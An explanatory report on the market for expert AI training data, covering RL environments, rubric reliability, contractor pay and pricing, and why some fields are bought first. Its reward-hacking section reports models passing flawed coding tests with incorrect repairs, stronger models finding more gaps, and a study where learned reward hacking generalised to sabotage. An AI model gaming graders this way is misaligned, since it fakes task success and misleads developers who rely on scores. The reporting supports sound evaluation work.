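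A spreadsheet environment is an imitation of Microsoft Excel. In a typical task, the model is given a table of sales and has to make a pivot table of revenue by region, which the grader compares with a reference solution. The imitation takes much more work to build than a repository, but it can support hundreds of tasks.

Both designs have weaknesses. Many repairs may pass a program's tests, but an experienced engineer would prefer the ones that make later changes easier. An imitation website or application may not work properly. One researcher complained to Barber and Denain that "what everyone does is vibe code a buggy website which isn't useful", meaning that developers have an AI model write the imitation and barely check it. If a button in the copy does nothing, a model may fail a task it could have done, or learn a way round a fault that the real product doesn't have.

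The most elaborate environments imitate a whole office. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes 33 such "worlds" that Mercor built for a benchmark with 480 tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law. Teams of professionals spent 5 to 10 days carrying out a project, in roles such as partner or analyst, with one person playing the customer. They sent emails and produced spreadsheets and slide decks, leaving an average of 166 files in each world. Experts then wrote tasks that a model could complete only with those files and the software provided.

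Workers on Mercor's projects described the same method to Dzieza. One said they spent several 16-hour days producing documents for an imaginary company. The documents then went to another team to use for stumping a model. A mention of "Management Consulting World No. 133" suggests that Mercor has made many more worlds than it has published.

Tasks can be unrealistic even when they are set in a world full of realistic documents. The investment bankers who worked on *BankerToolBench* (2026), a rival test, criticised existing professional benchmarks for oversimplifying tasks, using incomplete rubrics and leaving out essential parts of junior bankers' work. APEX-Agents' banking tasks take a person 1.36 hours on average, only 17 per cent require a file as output, and they average fewer than three grading criteria each. Vidgen and colleagues reply, in effect, that a single figure may depend on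 getting many steps right. That is a fair defence of the tasks' difficulty, but it does not answer the complaint that bankers spend much of their time on complicated files that are harder to grade.

### Review and disagreement between experts

A second expert usually reviews the first one's work. For PRBench, this reviewer edited the task and sent back comments, and software checked that the criteria followed the rules. An independent expert then marked each criterion as valid or not. The experts agreed 93.9 per cent of the time.

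The experts agreed less about whether particular answers met the criteria. Pairs of PRBench experts had a Cohen's kappa of 0.589, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For example, two lawyers can agree that an answer should explain the main risk clearly but disagree about whether it does. The best model graders agreed with the experts about as much as the experts agreed with each other.

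Doctors have similar difficulties. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians and found a split verdict in 22.5 per cent of cases. Only 2.4 per cent of the variation in verdicts came from some physicians being generally stricter than others, so removing a few harsh markers would hardly help. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while real medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. A vendor can therefore reduce disagreement by writing fuller cases, though this factor explained only about 3 per cent of the variation. The physicians agreed most on answers that were clearly good or clearly bad, but training also requires distinguishing between answers of middling quality.

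Agreement also depends on the subject. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4 per cent of the time. Agreement, measured on a kappa scale for several judges, was 0.50 for law and regulation and 0.35 for the arts. A model trained on the arts comparisons would therefore learn from less consistent judgements.

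Vendors can raise agreement by asking narrower questions. Mercor's criteria for APEX-Agents cover specific, essential elements of an answer, and its model grader matched human verdicts on 98.5 per cent of 747 checks, which gives a kappa of about 0.96. The comparison with PRBench is inexact because PRBench's figure measures agreement between experts. Still, the comparison helps explain why a vendor might prefer criteria such as "states the correct share price" to "explains the valuation clearly", even if the customer cares about both.

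Inconsistent verdicts do more damage in training than in an exam, because the model keeps adjusting to them. *RAR^2* (2026), by researchers at the Chinese company Tencent and several universities, graded the same answers repeatedly during training. On HealthBench, criteria with unstable verdicts made up more than 40 per cent of the training signal. Averaging repeated verdicts helps. If a share *φ* of the variation in single verdicts reflects real differences between answers, a standard formula gives the share for the average of *K* verdicts as *Kφ* / (1 + (*K* − 1)*φ*). With *φ* at 0.2, averaging five verdicts raises the share to 0.56.

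The Tencent team also ignored criteria that were too noisy to trust, which raised a small model's HealthBench score from 46.2 to 49.7 per cent. When the team made the grader always choose its most probable verdict, the grader became more consistent, but its agreement with experts fell by more than 15 per cent.

### Setting the difficulty

The vendor or the buyer also runs a model on each task many times to see how often it succeeds. Because a model learns nothing when all its attempts score the same, Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3 per cent, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts.

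The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts explains these numbers. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, that chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a pass rate of 2 per cent, 64 attempts have about a 73 per cent chance of including a success. At 0.1 per cent the chance is about 6 per cent, so a buyer who trains on such tasks would usually pay for 64 attempts without getting a single success. With 128 attempts, the chances rise to about 92 and 12 per cent.

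You can't tell from a string of failures alone whether a task is difficult or impossible. A sound task with a 2 per cent pass rate will produce 64 failures in a row about 27 per cent of the time, and a task that is impossible because a file is missing will do so every time. The usual check is a blind solve, in which an expert who didn't work on the task attempts it. Mercor did this for 96 of the APEX-Agents tasks and found a minor fault in the prompt, rubric or labels of 10 per cent of them.

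These thresholds are far below the 20 to 80 per cent range that Lambert says many developers use. Timing may explain part of the difference. One interviewee suggested a mixture of tasks with pass rates of 0, 5 and 30 per cent, because a model that improves on the easier ones may begin to solve the others. The buyer might drop a task once its pass rate reaches about 70 per cent. Partial credit also makes hard tasks more useful. Even if no attempt at the lease task earns all 40 points, the model can learn from the difference between attempts that earn 10 and those that earn 30.

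Models also get harder to stump with each new version. A linguist told Dzieza that he used to submit three or four rubrics a week for questions that stumped the model. By late 2025 it could find the right papers on any obscure theory or Indigenous language he asked about, and he was lucky to finish one rubric a week. His colleagues had the same trouble, and the project ended.

### Reward hacking and broken tasks

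Interviewees told Barber and Denain that resistance to reward hacking was the most important quality of a task. As one put it, "high reward must mean the task was actually solved, not hacked". For example, a model might look up the solution or find it in a later version of the code that the vendor forgot to remove. Preventing this takes many rounds of checking.

Private tasks are closed to outsiders, but audits of public ones have found many faults. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined 49 tasks from a widely used set of software repairs. When Claude Sonnet 4 tried to get past the tests, it succeeded on 22.4 per cent of the tasks with a repair that behaved differently from the correct one. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 57.8 per cent, or about 22 per cent if we count only differences on cases that the task's description mentions.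 By either count, the stronger model found more gaps, so a task may become unsafe to train on as models improve.

Rajan also used models to review 873 of the successful attempts that developers had used to train an open coding model. The review classified 6.9 per cent, or about one in fifteen, as wrong repairs that the tests had accepted. A second review put the possible range at 6.4 to 10.5 per cent. These examples would have taught the coding model to do the job badly.

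Tests can also reject correct work, so a model is penalised for a right answer. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit that found this fault in at least 59.4 per cent of 138 hard tasks from the same set. Repairs are slow. The maintainers of another set, SWE-bench Pro, took 404 hours of engineers' time to repair or remove 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan then sampled 100 tasks from the new version and still found 23 whose tests accepted an incorrect solution.

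Buyers therefore have to keep checking after delivery. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports 305 fixes across 114 collections of environments during training, even though its developers had audited the environments beforehand. Some environments leaked the answers, and others included problems with no text. Besides wasting computing, flawed environments may teach models to cheat. The paper cites a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, which found that models that learned reward hacking in coding environments went on to misbehave in other ways, including sabotage. Tasks that vendors sell privately may be better than these public ones, because customers pay for quality control, or worse, because fewer people examine them.

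### Haste, chatbots and sudden changes

Some faults stem from experts' working conditions. Nearly every Mercor worker Dzieza interviewed said demands rose and time limits shrank as projects went on. A retail specialist had eight hours to write each stumper, then five, then three and a half. She turned off the monitoring software and asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot how to write a request that they couldn't answer. Then she had another chatbot check whether the result sounded like AI and make it sound more human.

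Vendors forbid this, and their employees told Dzieza that they struggle constantly to keep AI-written work out. When it gets through, the buyer has paid for knowledge its model lacks and received knowledge that a chatbot already has. This is a more direct problem than the usual reason, which Dzieza gives, that models get worse when they train on other models' output. The usual reason can't be the whole explanation, since AI companies deliberately use large amounts of synthetic data. If the specialist also let a chatbot write her rubrics, RubricBench's results suggest that grading would become much less accurate.

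Monitoring may worsen the problem of short deadlines. The television producer sometimes switched off the monitoring software and worked unpaid because he feared that Mercor would drop him for exceeding the target time. If enough people do this, the vendor will record less time than the tasks really take, and will probably make its next deadlines too short as well.

The buyer's changes of plan add to the pressure. Once the experts have finished enough tasks for a batch, the project stops while the AI company finds out how the data affects its model, and the company may then return with a slightly different request. If the new instructions make each task take longer than the vendor's cost estimate assumed, the vendor either cuts pay or pushes people to work faster. Katya's first project stopped two days after she joined and was over within the week. A Mercor spokesperson told Dzieza that project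 work can pause or end at any time, and that many complaints came from people who had expected something like a full-time job.

Dzieza did not measure the quality of the data, and people with complaints may have been more willing to talk to him. But Barber and Denain heard similar concerns from the buying side, where a researcher asked how to make sure that contractors were "not just using LLMs". Interruptions to projects also waste the training contractors have received. If the AI company decides that it now wants only organic chemists, the vendor removes everyone else from the project, including people who have just learned to write a good rubric. A senior employee at one vendor described a purchase falling through and leaving "a thousand people you've trained" with nothing to do.

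## What does expert data cost, and what sets the price?

An AI company can buy expert data by the hour, by the task or by the environment. An hour of a lawyer's time may cost a couple of hundred dollars, and an environment that convincingly copies a business application may cost several hundred thousand. Vendors don't publish price lists, so the evidence on pay comes mostly from job advertisements, and the evidence on task and environment prices from a small number of insiders.

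### What the experts earn

Most of the work pays less than the rates in headlines. AITraining.jobs, a job board that earns commission on some sign-ups, gives a median advertised rate of $50 an hour on 5 December 2026 for all kinds of work, including transcription (*AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, 2026). For coding, the median was $60, with most listings between $35 and $140, according to its *AI Training Coding Jobs* (2026).

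Mercor, which concentrates on specialists, pays more. Its average was $85 an hour in October 2025, according to Contrary Research, and $110 an hour one year later, according to EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour*. Individual experts may not have got a 29 per cent rise, because the average also goes up when a vendor hires more doctors and fewer translators. Mercor's website gives an average "contracted rate" of $90, which may be averaged over job offers rather than hours worked.

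Individual listings vary far more. Fortune (2026) found Mercor offering $10 an hour to bilingual workers and up to $150 to finance experts. By October 2026, listings on the wider market offered up to $120 for software engineers, $170 for specialists in condensed-matter physics and $400 for civil rights lawyers. In a Financial Times profile of Mercor, Staton reports that radiologists earn up to $375. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) reports even higher pay, and one contractor told its columnist that they would never make this much again.

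Even within one profession, pay depends heavily on who is hiring. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from AITraining.jobs, compares the median rates that platforms advertised in the four weeks to 4 December 2026.

| Field | Highest-paying platform | Lowest-paying platform | Platforms compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake) | $37 (Invisible) | 15 |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge) | $18 (Volga Partners) | 17 |
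| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | 11 |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | 18 |

Some of these gaps exist because platforms recruit in different countries. But among roles open to US residents, the best-paying platform typically advertised more than four times the rate of the worst-paying one for the same kind of work.

### Why pay varies so much

Vendors have to offer experts more per hour than they could earn doing something else. *Is Mercor the Future of the (White Collar) Gig Economy?*, by gadallon, collects an undated set of Mercor listings in which physicians could earn $200 an hour and biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience $60 to $80. Both have trained for many years, but a hospital pays a physician much more than a university pays a junior biologist.

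The median coding job in AI training pays $60 an hour, which would be a pay cut for a typical American software developer. The median developer in the US earns $135,980 a year, according to official figures in MobiusEngine Jobs' *AI jobs post a median $170,500 a year*. That is about $65 an hour over 2,080 working hours, not counting health insurance and paid leave. AI training makes more sense as a second income, for someone between jobs, or for a developer in a country with lower salaries. Experts would cost less in a year when ordinary jobs were hard to find.

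Outside earnings can't explain every price, since civil rights lawyers are not usually the best-paid lawyers. A listing at $400 an hour is probably for work that few people could do, perhaps at short notice. Some knowledge is also scarce because employers refuse to sell it. Most of Mercor's workers used to work for law firms, investment banks and other secretive businesses, according to *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share*. An AI company can't easily buy a bank's deal files, but it can pay a former banker to write a realistic imitation. Foody argues that the knowledge in employees' heads belongs to them. He said Mercor tells contractors not to upload documents from a former workplace, but conceded that at Mercor's size "there are things that happen".

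Screening also raises pay, because it shrinks the pool and gives the buyer some assurance about the experts who remain. Mercor uses an AI interview and a background check, and some roles also require written exercises, according to Contrary Research. An expert who passes an assessment can reuse it for similar projects, so the vendor spreads the cost of testing her over several jobs. The cheapest platforms in the rate card may screen less and offer easier work. A "law" listing, for example, could be for a partner writing a rubric or for a graduate sorting documents.

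Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary*, a guide for applicants, calls expertise and credentials "by far the single biggest lever" on pay. They clearly matter, but pay for the same lawyer varies sevenfold across the platforms in the table.

A high hourly rate may not amount to much income. Mercor pays out a little over $4 million a day, or about $28 million a week. Divided among the 30,000 people who work on its platform in a typical week, that is about $930 each. At $90 an hour, they would be working roughly ten hours a week, or fewer if the number of contractors has grown since Mercor last reported it. At those hours the work is a side job, and a radiologist who keeps her hospital post has little reason to accept a low rate for it.

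### What the buyer pays

The AI company also pays the vendor's share. Contrary Research gives Mercor's mark-up as about 35 per cent in early 2024, but also refers to a 35 per cent "take rate". A mark-up is added to the expert's pay, so an expert's hourly pay of $110 would lead to a bill of about $149. A take rate is a share of the bill, which would then be about $169. The higher figure is closer to Mercor's current business. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, puts the contractors' share at 60 to 70 per cent, which would make the bill between $157 and $183.

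These hourly costs help explain the price of a task. Suppose a lawyer takes eight hours to write a prompt, a model answer and a rubric, and a colleague spends two hours reviewing them. At $110 an hour they earn $1,100, and if that is two thirds of the bill, the AI company pays $1,650. If the vendor cuts the writing time to three and a half hours, as one did to the retail specialist who turned to chatbots, the bill falls to about $910. Shorter time limits are one of the easiest ways for a vendor to lower its price or widen its margin, and the buyer may not notice the loss in quality until it trains a model on the data.

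Tasks for a public benchmark can cost more. Mercor said it spent over $500,000 on the 200 tasks in its first professional benchmark, APEX, or more than $2,500 each. Each task would take a professional one to eight hours, and the rubrics averaged 29 criteria.

### Tasks, websites and whole applications

Several insiders told Barber and Denain that an RL task usually costs $200 to $2,000. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, SemiAnalysis, 2026) puts the price of a simple website copy at about $20,000. The figure for complex products such as Slack comes from a single interviewee.

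| What the AI company buys | Reported price | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Typical RL task | $200 to $2,000 | Several interviewees, through Barber and Denain |
| Unusually complex software task | Up to $20,000, rarely | Interviewees, through Barber and Denain |
| Copy of a simple website | About $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| Detailed replica of a product such as Slack | About $300,000 | One interviewee, through Barber and Denain |
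| Exclusive rights | 4 to 5 times the non-exclusive price | Two founders, through Barber and Denain |

An environment can cost little per task if many tasks share it. If 200 tasks share a $20,000 website, the website adds $100 to the cost of each. A $300,000 replica adds $1,500 per task if it supports 200 tasks, but only $300 if it supports 1,000. The buyer also keeps the environment for later models. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies to train its ChatGPT agent, which at $20,000 each would come to at least $4 million. Developers abroad often build these copies, which keeps the price down.

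A detailed replica costs more because more of it has to work. It can also be more useful, since a company can combine several products. A model might work in a code editor, look things up in a browser and, halfway through, receive a Slack message asking for a different feature.

Software tasks are cheapest when a program can make them from existing code. Kourabi and Patel describe an automated process that started with 450,000 proposed changes to public programs. It kept those with a clear description and suitable tests, then checked that the tests failed before the change and passed after it. That left 21,336 usable tasks, fewer than one in twenty. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks taken from the code-sharing site GitHub. Even at $200 each, the bottom of Barber and Denain's range, a comparable set from vendors would have cost nearly $5 million.

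A drawback of public code is that every competitor can use it too. Kourabi and Patel believe that buyers are acquiring defunct start-ups for their private code, which no rival model has trained on.

### Paying to keep a task from competitors

Exclusivity can change the price of a task more than the task's subject does. A task that costs $1,000 on ordinary terms would cost $4,000 to $5,000 if the vendor promised not to sell it to anyone else. The ratio looks reasonable for a vendor with about five potential large customers, since the exclusive buyer has to make up for the lost sales.

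Lost sales can't be the whole explanation, because Kourabi and Patel find that most environment start-ups have only one to three customers and that most sell on exclusive terms. A firm with so few customers may not be giving up four other sales. Part of the premium probably pays for the lead over competitors, or for keeping the buyer's plans secret. The premium also makes the usual price range of $200 to $2,000 harder to interpret, because the range could cover both exclusive and non-exclusive sales. A $2,000 task might be four times as elaborate as a $500 one, or it might be the same task sold exclusively.

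### Do cheap tasks waste computing?

An AI company also pays for the computing it uses on each task. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argue that this cost should largely determine how much the company spends on the task itself. They work at Mechanize, which sells RL tasks, and their article ends by inviting readers to apply for jobs there.

Their calculation starts from the $15 that xAI charged customers per million output tokens for its Grok 4 model. By their account, an attempt at a leading RL task in August 2025 took about 100,000 tokens, so it cost $1.50. At 64 attempts per task, as with DeepSeek's R1, one training run costs $96 per task. Each task is reused in later experiments and training runs, and five uses bring the total to $480. This agrees with their advice that spending much less than about $500 on a task was already inefficient.

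The better-known figure of $2,400 was a projection for about a year later. Epoch AI had observed that models' attempts were getting five times longer each year. At 500,000 tokens, an attempt costs $7.50, a run of 64 attempts costs $480, and five runs cost $2,400. Erdil and colleagues predicted that AI companies would then pay a few thousand dollars per task when training their best models.

The argument depends on tasks and computing being complementary, meaning that each is worth more when the other is good. Suppose a company can buy a rough task for $200 or a careful one for $1,000. With $480 of computing added, the totals are $680 and $1,480, so the careful task is the better buy if the model learns at least 2.2 times as much from it. With $2,400 of computing, the totals are $2,600 and $3,400, and the model only has to learn 1.3 times as much. The saving on a rough task matters less as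 the company spends more on computing.

Erdil and colleagues predict that spending on tasks should rise in proportion to spending on computing, but that also depends on how much a task improves when the buyer pays more for it. If a second review removes nearly all of a task's faults for $300, paying another $2,000 gains little, however much computing the buyer uses.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, agreed with the direction of the argument but thought it overstated spending on the average environment by perhaps ten times or more. He estimated that a long attempt costs between 10 cents and $1. Many training tasks are shorter than the hardest software jobs, and the price of a model's output could easily be three times what the computing costs the company. He also expected companies to spend about a tenth as much on environments as on RL computing,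 because they already know how to buy more computing in bulk and can't increase their supply of good tasks as quickly.

His estimate greatly affects the choice above. If computing costs $48 per task, a tenth of the $480, the careful task has to teach more than four times as much as the rough one. In its defence, Mechanize argues that an AI company could have sold the computing to customers at the full price, so that price is the real cost of using it for training. This argument is good when demand exceeds what the company can supply, but weaker for spare capacity at night.

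Barber and Denain's interviews took place before the year was up, so they can't settle the matter. Their price range is mostly below Mechanize's prediction, though much of it is above a tenth of that prediction. The range describes tasks that vendors sell, and an average that also included the thousands of coding tasks produced automatically would be much lower and closer to Greenblatt's view. He found it more plausible that companies would pay thousands of dollars for some excellent tasks than for typical ones, which is consistent with the rare $20,000 software task.

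### When synthetic data is the better purchase

A buyer might avoid most of these costs by having a model make the data. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, tested this for preference data by giving human-made and model-made data the same budget. They trained three small open models, Olmo 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, to give helpful answers and to summarise Reddit posts. Each had seven or eight billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Another model then chose the better of each answer and a reference answer.

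The researchers estimated that each human comparison cost $1.30, based on what an earlier project had paid crowd workers. A synthetic comparison cost about one cent for helpfulness and two cents for summaries. So $400 bought 307 human comparisons or roughly 39,000 synthetic comparisons of helpful answers.

Synthetic data did at least as well as human data at every budget where both were tested, from $100 to $1,000. Most of the improvement came within the first few hundred dollars. Human data became competitive only at $13,000 and only for helpfulness, where it beat the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen but not for Olmo. Human data never caught up in summarising. With $13,000 of it, Llama's summaries won 59 per cent of comparisons, against 72 per cent for the best version trained on synthetic data.

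Training on a little human data could even make a model worse. Before training, Qwen won 41 per cent of the summary comparisons, but after training on $300 of human data it won only 20 per cent. It needed about $7,800 of human data to get back to 41 per cent. Mixtures of the two kinds of data nearly always did worse than the better kind alone.

With synthetic data, however, helpfulness stopped improving well before $1,000, and Olmo's win rate fell from 88 to 79 per cent at that budget. Banerjee and colleagues attribute this to the data's quality, since every example came from one small model and one judge. With human data, helpfulness was still improving at the highest budget, but the quality of the data varied a great deal. One set, with preferences inferred from Reddit scores, made all three models less helpful than they were without training.

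These results are good evidence against paying crowd workers for ordinary comparisons, at least for small models. They are much weaker evidence against paying $1,000 for a legal task, because the human data came from crowd workers and internet users, not specialists, and most models can already recognize a pleasant answer. Small models can also learn from larger or better-trained ones, but a company with the strongest model has no better model to copy. If no available model can correctly state when a tenant loses the right to end a lease, a hundred thousand examples from those models won't supply the rule.

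The units also differ. A preference comparison provides one choice to learn from, while a task can produce hundreds of scored attempts. Mechanize assumes 64 attempts per use and five uses, so a $1,000 task provides 320 attempts at about $3 each. A fair test would give two teams the same budget, have one buy specialist tasks and the other generate tasks with the best available model, and compare the results on real professional work. Banerjee and colleagues did not attempt this, and a stronger generator might also improve the synthetic results.

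### The text that AI companies get for nothing

Expert data looks expensive partly because most other training data is free. Developers collect pretraining text from the internet and other sources. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimated what it would cost to pay people to write that text for 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024.

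The estimate is deliberately low. It assumes that writers produce 30 words a minute without stopping to think and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. That is about a fifth of a cent per word, or $642 for a 300,000-word textbook. The same method puts the cost of writing the Encyclopaedia Britannica at $85,560, but its publisher spent $32 million on one edition.

Even so, the text would generally have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model. The ratio was about 300 for GPT-4 and about 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3, which was unusually cheap to train. Several recent datasets would each have cost more than $10 billion, which is comparable to what the whole industry spends on human data in a year. For three of the ten developers that Kandpal and Raffel examined, the text would have cost more than the company's annual revenue.

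Their figure is the cost of replacing the text, and they use it to argue that writers deserve compensation. It isn't a forecast of what the text would sell for, since developers would buy much less if they had to pay, and would drop the least useful pages first. But the comparison helps explain the price of expert data. A model may learn more from a textbook than from a rubric, yet the textbook's author often gets nothing because a developer can copy the book without her agreement. The rubric doesn't exist until someone pays a specialist to write it, so she can refuse to work for less than she wants.

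### What would make prices rise or fall

Buyers are trying to push prices down. Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 companies selling environments and believe Anthropic works with over a dozen of them. Anthropic is often a new firm's first customer, and they think it wants enough suppliers to turn some environments into a standard product. It requires most vendors to use a common technical format, which also makes them easier to replace. OpenAI is building its own team, and Chinese investors are backing local suppliers that would charge less than American ones.

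Some current prices may be too low to last. A start-up with investors' money can sell an environment for less than it cost to build, but would have to raise the price if that money ran out. Established vendors also expect to keep more of each sale. Mercor forecasts a 56 per cent margin for 2030. At that margin, an AI company would pay $250 for an hour of work that earned the expert $110, unless Mercor's few large customers bargained the price down.

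More experts would also bring prices down. Foody told Advisor Perspectives that Mercor plans to expand its contractor base "by many orders of magnitude". Three orders of magnitude would take 30,000 contractors to 30 million, so he can't have meant this literally for radiologists. The supply of people who can check a spreadsheet or judge an email could grow quickly, unlike the supply of condensed-matter physicists.

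Automation is likely to widen that difference. AI models that write better software can build website copies more cheaply, and some companies already use models to write rubrics. Kourabi and Patel see great promise in this, but they found that AI companies still concentrate on rubrics written by people. RubricBench's results suggest these are much more accurate than those written by models. But as models get harder to stump, each successful task takes more of an expert's time. If someone working 20 hours a week at $110 an hour went from three or four rubrics a week to one, as the linguist did, the pay per rubric would rise from about $630 to $2,200 with no increase in the hourly rate.

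## Why do AI companies buy data in some fields and not in others?

Price alone rarely decides which fields AI companies buy data in. They hire both radiologists and bilingual workers, though a radiologist's hour costs many times as much, and a leading company could afford many more fields than it covers. The choice also depends on five other factors: the revenue a company expects from a field, how reliably a grader can score the work, whether a published benchmark covers it, whether experts and source material are available, and where the current model fails. AI companies keep their orders secret, so the evidence comes mainly from people in the trade and from the tests the companies compete on.

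### Mathematics and code, then office work

Barber and Denain's interviewees agreed that AI companies bought tasks in mathematics and code first. Mathematics tasks are easy to produce because a problem with a checkable answer doesn't need simulated software around it. Coding tasks took more work to set up but had a huge market. Demand for them remains strong, though the tasks have changed. At first the model only had to fix a program so that it passed its tests, but in newer tasks it works in an engineer's usual environment, with a code editor, a shared repository and a list of jobs to do.

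Office work came next. The founder who told Barber and Denain that AI companies favour "what's valuable and what is quantifiable" expected demand for it to "explode" for that reason. Expense reports, for example, are valuable to automate because nearly every business files them, and quantifiable because a program can check whether the right figures are in the right boxes. Office work probably came later than code because someone first had to build imitations of the business software, and models had to become able to use it.

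This order doesn't show whether value or ease of grading matters more, since code is both valuable and easy to grade. Mathematics is more informative, because it is easy to grade but few customers pay for it directly. AI companies bought a lot of mathematics data early, but one interviewee now thinks "math might be shrinking", and a founder said that practice in mathematics carries over less well to other abilities. If they are right, easy grading is enough to start purchases in a field but not to sustain them.

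Interviewees expected the next tasks to be longer, with a model using several programs before it submits anything. Such tasks are closer to what customers want but expensive to train on. Patel and AJ say that longer attempts slow down every round of training, and that tasks involving computer use can run for hours.

### Five influences on a purchase

Suppose an AI company has the staff to run one more data project and is choosing between tax accounting and wildlife conservation. It would expect more revenue from tax accounting, because millions of businesses pay accountants and few organisations pay for conservation plans.

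Tax work is also easier to grade than conservation work. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* argues that AI learns a task more easily when the result is easier to check. It lists five properties that help: people agree on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the score closely tracks quality, and solutions can be ranked instead of only passed or failed. A calculation of the tax due on a set of accounts has most of these properties, while a plan to save a wading bird has almost none, since it may take ten years to find out whether the birds recovered. The programmer Willison (2025) quotes a similar view from Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks the best predictor of whether AI will learn a task is whether it can practise it. To practise, the AI has to be able to start again, make many attempts efficiently and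 get a score for each.

Wei's "law" is a rule of thumb that he supports with examples, not measurements. He also says that people can make work easier to check by writing an answer key or software tests in advance. An expert's rubric does the same for prose. A field may therefore look hard to grade only because no company has yet paid anyone to write the criteria.

A published benchmark gives the buyer a ready-made measure of progress and public recognition for improving on it. In the Lenny's Podcast episode *The $1B AI company training ChatGPT, Claude & Gemini* (2025), Surge founder Edwin Chen said that some AI companies doubt academic benchmarks matter much but train for them anyway, because their marketing teams need results that competitors also report. Others, he said, ignore the benchmarks and concentrate on real work. Chen has a reason to criticise benchmarks because he sells expert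 evaluations as an alternative, but Mercor's chief executive, who publishes benchmarks, also says that customers often start from a leaderboard.

There may be no good benchmark for conservation, and *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) offers an economic explanation. It models a developer who pays the whole cost of a valid test, including experts, contamination checks and regular updates, but captures only a share α of its value to society. Because α is less than one, the developer stops investing too early, at the point where α times the benefit of a further improvement equals its cost. The argument applies to every field, but the shortfall should be worst where few paying customers would use the results.

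AI companies seldom struggle to find experts, and a weak job market has made it easier. According to beSpacific, job postings on Handshake fell by more than 16 per cent in the year to August 2025, while each one attracted 26 per cent more applications. Source material is harder to get, because many employers guard their files. According to *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share*, Mercor has advertised for founders or technology chiefs of start-ups who could authorise access to a large working codebase, and said that a few had accepted. Tax rules, by contrast, are public, so an accountant can write a realistic case without client files.

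Finally, the company looks at what its model gets wrong. Reinforcement learning needs a mixture of successes and failures, so the company tends to buy data in fields where the model succeeds occasionally, and those fields change with each new version. A researcher also told Barber and Denain that tasks should draw on common skills, which makes data from an isolated speciality less attractive. A tax project, for example, gives the model practice with spreadsheets and official forms, which many other jobs also involve.

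### How effort moves to measured work

Economists studied a similar problem long before AI companies began buying data. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, considered an employer who wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. Their main example was a proposal to pay teachers based on pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing, and more on the basic skills tested.

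In the model, the strain on the worker depends on the total attention he gives to all his tasks, so an hour spent on one makes an hour on another harder. He divides his time so that the last hour on each task brings the same reward. When the employer raises the reward for one task, he moves time to it from the others, even if the employer values those just as highly.

Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that it can be best to pay no bonus, even for work that can be measured. For example, a builder may have to divide his effort between finishing a kitchen on time, which the homeowner can measure, and getting the details right, which she can't. If careless work makes the whole job worthless to her, any bonus for finishing on time does harm, because the builder will put all his effort into speed. She does better to pay a fixed sum and rely on the reasonable amount of care he is willing to take without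 a bonus.

An AI company's data team is in a similar position to the builder. It has limited staff and gets credit from managers, customers and leaderboards. The homeowner's solution isn't available, because no single person sets all these rewards and can reduce the one for high benchmark scores. An easier solution to apply is Holmstrom and Milgrom's finding that an employer should group easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another. An AI company could give a separate team its own budget for work such as conservation, so that the team would not have to compete with tax accounting for money.

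A small calculation shows how large the effect could be. Its numbers are an illustration, not an estimate of what any company does. Suppose that progress in tax accounting and in conservation has equal true value, and that the gain in each field equals the square root of what the company spends on it. The company can measure progress in tax, so it gets full credit there. Progress in conservation is hard to see and earns one fifth of the credit. With a budget of 100, of which *x* goes to tax, the company maximises its total credit:

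√*x* + (1/5) × √(100 − *x*)

The company earns the most credit when another dollar would earn the same credit in either field. That happens when conservation gets 1/25 of what tax gets, so about 96 per cent of the budget goes to tax and 4 per cent to conservation. The true gain is then √96 + √4, or about 11.8. An even split would produce √50 + √50, or about 14.1, so the company gives up roughly 17 per cent of the possible gain. The loss depends heavily on how much credit the unmeasured field earns.

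| Credit for progress in conservation | Spending on tax | Spending on conservation | Total true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| One half | 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| One fifth | 96 | 4 | 11.8 |
| None | 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

At one fifth of the credit, conservation would have to be worth five times as much as tax to get an equal share of the money. A larger budget doesn't change the proportions. If the company spends 200, about 192 goes to tax and 8 to conservation. Conservation's gain rises from 2.0 to 2.8 and tax's from 9.8 to 13.9, so both fields improve but the gap between them widens.

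The square root makes the first dollars spent in a field the most productive. If gains were proportional to spending, conservation would get nothing. The example also assumes that training in one field does not help the other. If it did, the uneven split would do less harm.

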